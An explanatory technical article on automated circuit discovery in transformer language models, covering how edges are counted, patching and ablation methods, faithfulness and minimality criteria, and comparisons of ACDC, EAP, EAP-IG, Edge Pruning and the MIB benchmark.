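# How compact automatically discovered circuits in neural networks are, and how to test them

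## What a circuit is and how parts of a network are switched off

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, a circuit is a small set of a network's internal connections that is enough to produce one behaviour. Nobody writes down the procedures a trained network follows, so researchers try to recover them by examining its internals, one behaviour at a time. Since 2023, programs have done much of the searching. A researcher supplies a model, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour and a way to score the output, and the program returns a list of connections.

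Automatically discovered circuits are often short lists of a network's connections. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for the connections that make it complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Their program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, or about 0.2 per cent. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the same model for the connections behind a small grammatical task, and one of their runs returned 1,158, or 3.56 per cent. The usual next step is to call the list the mechanism, which implies that these connections are enough to produce the behaviour and that little else in the network contributes to it. The percentage supports neither claim until one knows what counts as a connection and what the remaining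 connections were doing during the test.

The word "circuit" was in use before automatic circuit searches, and its meaning has changed. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for image-recognition networks. Its circuits consisted of features (patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's snout) and the weighted links between them, and the aim was to work out an algorithm from the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed the corresponding mathematics for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then traced a circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, using larger parts of the network as nodes instead of features.

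Conmy and colleagues noticed that hand studies of this kind followed the same three steps: choose a behaviour, choose how finely to divide the network, then remove connections until little is left. They automated the third step, which produces a subgraph but doesn't explain what its parts do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a circuit only by its performance, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's score on a task. Calling that subgraph the mechanism returns to the 2020 sense of "circuit" without saying so. Most of the evidence comes from models between GPT-2 small and a few billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies now sell.

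### The network as a graph

A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each token position that passes through all the layers. Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks read from this total and add their outputs to it. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and copies information to the current position, mainly from the tokens with high weights. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the running total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

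Both kinds of component write by addition. If $x_i$ is the stream on entry to layer $i$, then

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

where $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads of that layer have added their part. Unroll the equation, and the stream at any depth is the input vector plus the output of every component so far. A head in layer 9 therefore reads a sum in which the output of a layer 0 head is one term, on the same footing as an output from layer 8. Elhage and colleagues speak of "virtual weights" between any two layers: the output weights of the earlier one multiplied by the input weights of the later one, which describe how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read.)

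The computational graph has an edge for every term in every such sum, so each component has an edge from every component that wrote before it. Heads also have three separate inputs. The query and the key decide which positions a head attends to, and the value decides what it copies, so each earlier component sends three edges to a head. With the layers of GPT-2 small numbered from 0 to 11, the count is:

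| Receiving node | Earlier nodes that write to it, in layer i | Edges over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads (12 per layer, 3 inputs each) | 1 + 13i | 36 × 870 = 31,320 |
| MLP blocks (1 per layer, which also read the heads of their own layer) | 13 + 13i | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

This total reproduces the figure that Chen and colleagues give, since 1,158 divided by 32,491 is 3.56 per cent. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) provides a separate check on part of the first row, with 28,512 candidate edges between heads in the same model. The remaining 2,808 edges into heads come from MLP blocks and the input. Edges into heads make up 96 per cent of the graph, so edge counts in GPT-2 small mostly reflect query, key and value inputs.

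The same weights can also yield a much larger graph, so a percentage of edges needs to be reported with the graph it refers to. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position. The graph of GPT-2 small then has about 590,000 edges on prompts for the grammatical task described in the next paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the graph has more than 25 million edges.

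### Indirect object identification

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This score is useful because components that raise the logits of all names equally do not affect it. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

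A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes that roughly carry it out. (Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.)

At the second "John", duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, more weakly, 0.10) attend back to the first. Induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and, more weakly, 5.8 and 5.9) attend instead to the word after the first "John", "went", because previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have copied information about "John" onto it. The duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it turns the attention of the next heads away from "John".

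The next heads, the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names and lower those names' logits, which makes the model less confident in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. A circuit without these heads can score higher than the full model, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a circuit matches the network. The other eight heads are backup name movers, which take over when the main ones are knocked out.

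The number 26 can make the circuit look more compact than it is, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running throughout. The model could still do the task when they knocked out any single block other than the first, but not when they knocked out all the later blocks together. Conmy and colleagues expressed the hand-found circuit as edges and counted 1,041, about 3.2 per cent of those in the graph.

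### Activation patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers replace its output with the output it would have had on a different prompt. The method needs a pair. The clean prompt is the one about Mary and John. A matching corrupted prompt is "When Alice and Bob went for a walk, Charlie gave an apple to", which has the same grammar but no repeated name, and so no right answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the procedure as three forward passes, that is, three runs of the model from input to output. For head 9.9 they would go like this:

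1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those outputs too.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but at head 9.9 substitute the output from the corrupted run. Everything later computes with what it now receives.

If the logit difference is lower in the third pass than in the first, head 9.9 was carrying information that distinguishes the two prompts. Wang and colleagues applied a refined version of this test to every head. The logit difference fell substantially for the three name movers and rose substantially for the two negative name movers.

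Path patching is a refinement of activation patching that matters when counting edges. Patching a whole head changes the input to all later components, while path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from that head and holds the other heads at their original values. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that ordinary patching cannot tell whether component A affects the output only through component B or also directly, and these are different circuits in a graph of edges.

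The three passes above are an example of noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising tests whether a part is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose A and B both feed C. If C needs both of them, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If C needs only one of them, noising either one alone does no harm, and denoising either one is enough to restore the behaviour. A researcher who noises components one at a time will therefore tend to miss parts that can substitute for each other. Denoising a single late component can restore the behaviour even when the circuit is much larger, because that component's clean value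 already contains the results of everything upstream.

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can detect. Wang and colleagues patched the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts that had random new names in the same pattern of repetition. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, a drop of less than a third. When they instead kept the repeated name and swapped the positions of the first two names, it fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong name. These heads mostly transmit information about position, so varying only the names would have understated their effect.

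### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To test a whole circuit, the researcher replaces the signal on every edge outside it in the same way, then runs the network with only the circuit intact. Replacing signals like this is called ablation, and there are three common replacements.

- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero, which destroys everything the edge carried, including any constant offset that later components rely on, and leaves nothing.
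- Mean ablation inserts the average over a reference set of prompts, which destroys whatever varies across that set and leaves whatever stays the same.
- Resample ablation inserts the value from a corrupted prompt, which destroys only the difference between the two prompts and leaves all that they share.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation instead. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the task depends on. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects had used it. They also cite Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who argued for it in 2022 on the grounds that zeros and averages both push the network too far from any state it could actually reach.

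That is a reasonable argument for using resampling to locate components, but a weaker one when the question is how little of the network is enough to do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between these prompts reveals the components that deal with the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts supply that information. During a resample test, the rest of the network still provides everything the two prompts have in common. Chen and colleagues report that circuits from such tests typically fail once zeros replace everything else. They call a subgraph that still works under zeros a sheaf, and their 1,158-edge subgraph is one. A result of 3 per cent under resampling therefore describes the part of the network that carries the difference between two prompts,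 while the same result under zeros describes a part that works on its own.

### The criteria in words and symbols

Let $G = (V, E)$ be the computational graph of a model $M$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph with edges $E_C \subseteq E$ that connect the input to the output. Its complement $\bar{C}$ has all the other edges, $E \setminus E_C$. The output on prompt $x$ is $C(x)$ when the circuit's edges carry their real values and an ablation replaces the values on the other edges. The average score over the task's prompts is $F(C)$ (for IOI, the average logit difference). Edge density is $|E_C| / |E|$.

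Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model. Wang and colleagues measure it as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which was 0.46 for their circuit, meaning it kept 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. Because this compares averages, a score that is too high on one prompt can offset one that is too low on another. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore take the gap on each prompt before averaging, using $\mathbb{E}\,|s(M(x), y) - s(C(x), y)|^k$, where $s$ is the score, $y$ the correct answer and $k$ is 1 or 2. Conmy and colleagues compare the full probability distributions over next tokens by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which also penalises a circuit for doing better than the model. On all three measures, a lower number means a more faithful circuit.

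Necessity is how much the model's performance on the task drops when only the circuit is ablated, $F(M) - F(\bar{C})$. A faithful circuit need not be necessary. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which can do the task. Each is perfectly faithful, but ablating just one of them doesn't reduce performance.

Completeness rules such cases out. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same nodes are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. If $C_1$ is the circuit and all of it is removed, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model can still use $C_2$. The gap is therefore large, and $C_1$ is incomplete. The number of subsets doubles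 with every added node, so in practice researchers can only sample them.

A circuit is minimal if every edge in it is necessary. Shi and colleagues test this by removing one edge $e$ at a time and measuring the change, $\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)|$, where $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without that edge. Wang and colleagues use a more lenient criterion for nodes. A node $v$ meets this criterion if there is some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit such that removing $v$ after $K$ has a large effect, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$.

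The two versions of the test give different results when parts of a circuit are redundant. In the example, $C_1$ and $C_2$ together form a complete circuit. It passes the lenient test because each half matters once the other is gone, but fails the one-edge test because removing any single edge changes nothing. $C_1$ alone can pass the one-edge test at half the edge density, even though it is incomplete.

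## How automated methods choose which edges to keep

An ideal search would check every subgraph and return the smallest faithful one. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form $2^{32{,}491}$ subgraphs, which is too many to check, so every practical method approximates this search. ACDC removes edges one at a time and measures how the output changes. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the importance of all the edges at once, and mask-learning methods train a switch for each edge. Each method has a setting that lets the researcher control, directly or indirectly, how many edges are kept.

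### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is the program with which Conmy and colleagues found their 68-edge circuit. It needs a set of clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each and a threshold $\tau$. Write $H$ for the subgraph that remains at any point, and $D(H)$ for the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of $H$, averaged over the prompts, with corrupted values on every edge outside $H$. The program then works as follows:

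1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Start with $H$ equal to the whole graph.
2. Go to the output node and take one of its incoming edges, $e$.
3. Put the corrupted value on $e$ and compute $D(H \setminus e) - D(H)$.
4. If this increase is smaller than $\tau$, remove $e$ for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back towards the input.

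ACDC tests each edge with earlier removals still in place, so it can handle simple redundancy. If two edges carry the same information, it removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and in one of their experiments the order changed the result. ACDC never reconsiders an edge, even if later removals make an earlier decision look wrong.

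The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia, a family of open language models, with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. For the 410-million-parameter model they used $\tau = 0.00025$, and ACDC removed about 77,000 of the 80,581 edges. The KL divergence could have reached about 19 if every removal had increased it by $\tau$, but they measured 0.29.

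A researcher therefore can't predict the circuit's size or quality from $\tau$ and has to try several values. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried eleven per model and discarded any value for which another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. From the remaining values, they picked one by hand whose circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, had a KL divergence below 0.5 and fell within an expected range of sizes. In the 410-million-parameter model, this gave a circuit of 3,444 edges, or 4.3 per cent of the total. The next threshold up gave 2,073 edges and the next one down gave 5,949, so the size reported for an ACDC circuit depends partly on which threshold the researcher chose.

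ACDC is slow because it tests each edge with a separate forward pass over the prompts. The number of edges, and so of passes, grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Because ACDC tests each edge only once, this growth isn't exponential, although one later comparison describes it that way. For Bayat Makou and colleagues, a single run took from 80 seconds on the smallest Pythia model to three and a half hours on the one with a billion parameters.

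### EAP and EAP-IG

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these thousands of tests with an estimate. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. The score of the edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L,$$

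where $L$ is a loss such as the negative logit difference, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$, computed on the clean prompt. The first factor is how far corruption moves the signal on the edge. The second is how fast the loss changes when the input of $v$ moves slightly. Their product estimates how much the loss would change if one patched that edge alone. A forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass supply everything needed for all the edges, however many there are. The program sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$, so the researcher sets the size of the circuit directly.

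The estimate is exact only if the loss changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose an edge carries a single number $z$ to an MLP block, the block outputs $\min(z, 1)$, and the logit difference equals that output. On the clean prompt $z$ is 3, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, which destroys the behaviour. But the function is flat at $z = 3$, so the gradient is 0. EAP therefore estimates the effect as $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$ and puts the most important edge in this small network at the bottom of the ranking.

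EAP can also overestimate effects. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line suggests that the estimates were too large by a factor of about two. EAP also fails completely when the loss is KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is 0, its minimum, so every gradient there is 0 too.

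Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected for flat regions by averaging the gradient over several points. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which input tokens matter to a model. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the input) of the clean and the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG runs the model on $m$ blends of the two and scores each edge as

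$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Suppose in the example that $z$ rises linearly with the blend. With $m = 5$, EAP-IG takes the gradient at $z$ = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. The true effect is −1. With ten steps the estimate is −0.9, and more steps bring it closer. In a real network the signal on an edge may not change linearly with the blend, so EAP-IG remains an approximation. It takes about $m$ times as long as EAP, and Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient. KL divergence also works as a loss here, since blended prompts have non-zero gradients.

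Once the edges have scores, a method must still choose which ones form the circuit. Taking the top $k$ can include an edge but none of the edges that feed into it, and such an edge carries only corrupted information and contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a node already in the circuit. This produced more faithful circuits than taking the top $k$. They aimed for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges and at least 85 per cent of its performance. On many of their six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's, though circuits built from exact patching scores sometimes outperformed both.

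### Learning a mask over the edges

ACDC decides about edges in sequence, and attribution methods score each one as if it were the only one to go. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the choice as one optimisation problem over all the edges together. Each edge from node $j$ to node $i$ gets a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and node $i$ receives

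$$\sum_j \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right),$$

where $y_j$ is the current output of node $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 lets the real signal through, a mask of 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the two, so gradient descent can adjust them gradually. The model's own weights stay frozen.

An ordinary transformer can't mask individual edges, because all its components read from the same running total of earlier outputs. With masks, each node needs its own version of that total. Edge Pruning therefore keeps a list of all previous outputs, which Bhaskar and colleagues call a disentangled residual stream, and adds them up separately for each node. The list uses a lot of memory.

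The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a term for sparsity,

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the current share of removed edges and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The program updates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as well, in the direction that increases the loss, so missing the target becomes more and more expensive. It draws the masks from a distribution that puts much of its weight on exactly 0 and exactly 1, which limits the damage when it finally rounds them. A further mask on each node can switch off all of that node's outgoing edges at once. Bhaskar and colleagues added it because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. The final target for $t$ mostly fixes the size of the circuit, though only loosely. Runs usually settle slightly below it, and the researchers recommend setting it above 1, a sparsity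 that no circuit can reach.

They compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts from 30 templates and keeping 3.4 per cent of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Run time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

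Bhaskar and colleagues give 0.69 as the divergence from picking one of the two names at random, so at this size only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. In another comparison on the same task, Edge Pruning's circuit with 1.2 per cent of the edges was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2 per cent. The three methods performed much more similarly at low sparsity when there was only one template, or when the task had just two plausible answers ("he" or "she"). Easy tasks may therefore make the methods that need less compute look better than they are.

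The largest model in the paper is CodeLlama-13B, with 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges in its graph. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False", and the search needed 32 H100 GPUs. When the prompt gave an instruction, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1,041 edges, or 0.03 per cent of the total, that answered 79.25 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. (By coincidence, the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has the same number of edges.) When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, the circuit had 1,464 edges and 87.25 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.25 per cent for the full model.

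Accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model. They gave the same answer as the model on only 90 and 91.25 per cent of the prompts, so they are sometimes right where the model is wrong, and vice versa. All of these circuits also ran with corrupted values on the other edges, so the result doesn't show that 1,041 edges could evaluate an expression by themselves.

DiscoGP, another mask-learning method, makes that stronger demand: it sets removed edges to zero. It also prunes individual weights along with the edges, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. Each mask depends on a trainable number $\ell$ through the Gumbel-sigmoid function,

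$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell + \log u - \log(1 - u)}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature $T$ controls how close $s$ usually comes to either end. The program rounds $s$ to 0 or 1 when it runs the network, but computes gradients as if it had used $s$ itself. The network therefore always runs with edges fully on or fully off, while the training signal stays smooth.

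DiscoGP's loss is the sum of three terms: one for fidelity, one for sparsity, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_s$, and one for completeness, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_c$. The fidelity term penalises the circuit for departing from the model's answers, and its sparsity term penalises open masks. Its completeness term adds a penalty if the rest of the model, run without the circuit, can still do the task. ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning have no comparable term. In a model with two identical sub-circuits, they can return one and discard the other without penalty, whereas DiscoGP penalises leaving a working copy outside the circuit. A larger sparsity weight $\lambda_s$ gives a smaller circuit, and a larger completeness weight $\lambda_c$ can give a bigger one. DiscoGP can therefore return circuits of different sizes for the same network if these weights change.

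### Combining scores with slower searches

Several newer methods use quick estimates to narrow a more careful search. Syed and colleagues had already found that running ACDC on the edges that survived EAP identified more of a known circuit than EAP alone. Hybrid attribution and pruning applies the same idea to learned masks, using attribution scores to discard most of the graph and Edge Pruning to search the rest. This saves time, but the search can't recover an edge that the estimate wrongly scored as zero, like the one in the example above. Multi-granular node pruning saves memory by learning masks on nodes instead of edges, at several sizes at once, from whole blocks down to single neurons.

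*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that produced more such combinations. One team used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, which speeds up training without ruling out any edge. The team also averaged the scores of several methods.

Another team kept the same scoring method but changed how the scores are used to select a circuit. It noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, so it drew repeated random samples from the training prompts (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose scores did not have a consistent sign across samples. It reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value. It also replaced greedy selection with integer programming, a standard way of finding the best combination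 of yes-or-no choices under constraints. This finds the circuit with the best total score, but each score is still an estimate of what one edge does by itself, so that circuit may not be the most faithful.

### The MIB benchmark

The competition used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built to compare methods under common conditions. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues paired every prompt with a fixed corrupted version and kept a private set of test prompts.

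MIB rates a method's circuits at many sizes and not just one. Let $C_k$ be the circuit the method produces when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, and let $F(\varnothing)$ be the score with every edge ablated. Faithfulness is then

$$f(C_k) = \frac{F(C_k) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

which is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the model's logit difference. The benchmark summarises the resulting curve in two numbers:

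$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely a circuit matches the model, and 0 is the best score. CMD is the relevant measure for studying how a model produces a behaviour, because a method can raise its CPR just by leaving out components like the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues measured $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, and joined the points with straight lines.

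To compare circuits made of edges with circuits made of nodes, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a single dimension of a node's output as the corresponding fraction of them. Some of the CMD scores, all with corrupted values on the removed edges, were:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
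| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned masks) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version described above, had the best average on both CMD and CPR. The version that blends activations inside the network was close behind on CMD, but the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. Node-level circuits did badly, probably because including a node adds so many edges.

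Oddly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few prompts because it is so slow, and they point out that it tests each edge in isolation. Such a test can miss redundant edges that an average of gradients detects. Suppose two edges carry $a$ and $b$, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is $\min(a + b, 1)$. Patching either edge alone changes nothing, so exact patching scores both at 0, although patching both destroys the behaviour. EAP-IG's blends shrink $a$ and $b$ together. Once both are below 0.5, the logit difference depends on each of them, so with many steps each edge gets a score of −0.5.

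EAP-IG no longer leads on every task and model. Arad and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, combining bootstrapping with integer programming reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5, slightly better than EAP-IG with blended inputs. But it did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG. The average of four methods had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43. A CPR above 1 means the circuits outperformed the full model, in this case by a wide margin.

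### EAP-IG and ACDC at the same size

The copying task in Pythia gives a very different impression of EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the number of edges in each ACDC circuit and let EAP-IG choose the same number. They then measured how often the circuit's top prediction was the right word, with corrupted values on all the other edges:

| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at the same size | EAP-IG accuracy with more edges |
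|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 (1.5 times as many) |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2 times) |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 (5 times) |

The full models with at least 160 million parameters get at least 93 per cent of these prompts right. EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered 2 to 15 per cent of that accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 per cent. The last column shows the smallest EAP-IG circuits that reached half of the full model's accuracy.

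This does not contradict MIB's ranking, because the published ranking does not include ACDC. EAP-IG came first in a comparison with other attribution methods, a few simpler baselines, and uniform gradient sampling, which is related to Edge Pruning and was included in its place to represent learned masks. It is not known how EAP-IG would compare with ACDC on MIB's tasks. It is also still unexplained why EAP-IG's CMD scores are close to perfect on several of those tasks when its circuits for copying barely work.

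MIB's CMD is an area over $k$ from 0 to 1, so about 95 per cent of the weight lies above 5 per cent of the edges and half of it lies above 50 per cent. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 2 per cent of the edges and matched the model from 5 per cent on, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method can therefore get a good CMD even if its circuits fail at the sizes that people usually call compact. The same weighting gives random edge scores a CMD of about 0.75, which is the value for circuits that recover nothing until they contain half the graph and reach the model's score only when they contain all of it.

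The weighting can't be the whole explanation. In the largest Pythia model, EAP-IG needed about 14 per cent of the edges to reach an accuracy of 0.60. On MIB's scale, where lower is better, a curve like that would score roughly 0.1 or more, well above EAP-IG's scores on IOI. The two tests also measure success differently. MIB compares the logit of the right answer with that of one alternative. Accuracy on the copying task requires the right word to beat some 50,000 other tokens, so a circuit could favour the right answer over the alternative and still fail because a third word scores higher.

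The copying test also gave ACDC some advantages. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's thresholds so that its circuits were both small and accurate, then built EAP-IG's circuits at the same sizes. For EAP-IG, they took the top-scoring edges instead of using the greedy search that Hanna and colleagues had found to be better, and they warn that this can produce disconnected sets of edges. Their implementation may also differ by blending the signals on the edges instead of the input embeddings. Their description of plain EAP as using the gradient at "zero mask value" suggests this, but they don't state it explicitly.

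I expect redundancy also affects which edges each method keeps. When two edges do the same job, ACDC drops one and keeps the other, while EAP-IG gives them similar scores and tends to keep or drop them together.

 With an equal budget, EAP-IG's circuit then covers less of the computation.

EAP-IG needed 14 per cent of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's edges to reproduce copying, while ACDC reproduced it better with 2.8 per cent. A large circuit may therefore result from a weak search as easily as from a behaviour that is spread widely through the network.

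### Why no output counts as the smallest circuit

ACDC does not always find the smallest possible circuit. Suppose a network handles one prompt correctly if edge $a$ or edge $b$ is intact, and another if edge $a$ or edge $c$ is intact. Edge $a$ alone is enough for both prompts. But if ACDC tests $a$ first, it removes it, because $b$ and $c$ still cover the two prompts. It must then keep both $b$ and $c$. The resulting circuit passes the one-edge test of minimality but is twice as large as necessary. With a hundred prompts, each with its own alternative to $a$, it would be a hundred times as large as necessary.

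Choosing the best order in advance is no easier than solving the original problem. In networks like this one, each prompt has a list of edges, at least one of which must stay, and the task is to find the smallest set that includes an edge from every list. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in its size unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

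In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed many versions of circuit discovery for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers, and found that many are intractable. Several stay intractable even when certain features of the network or the circuit are small, and even when an approximate answer would do. Some more modest goals are tractable.

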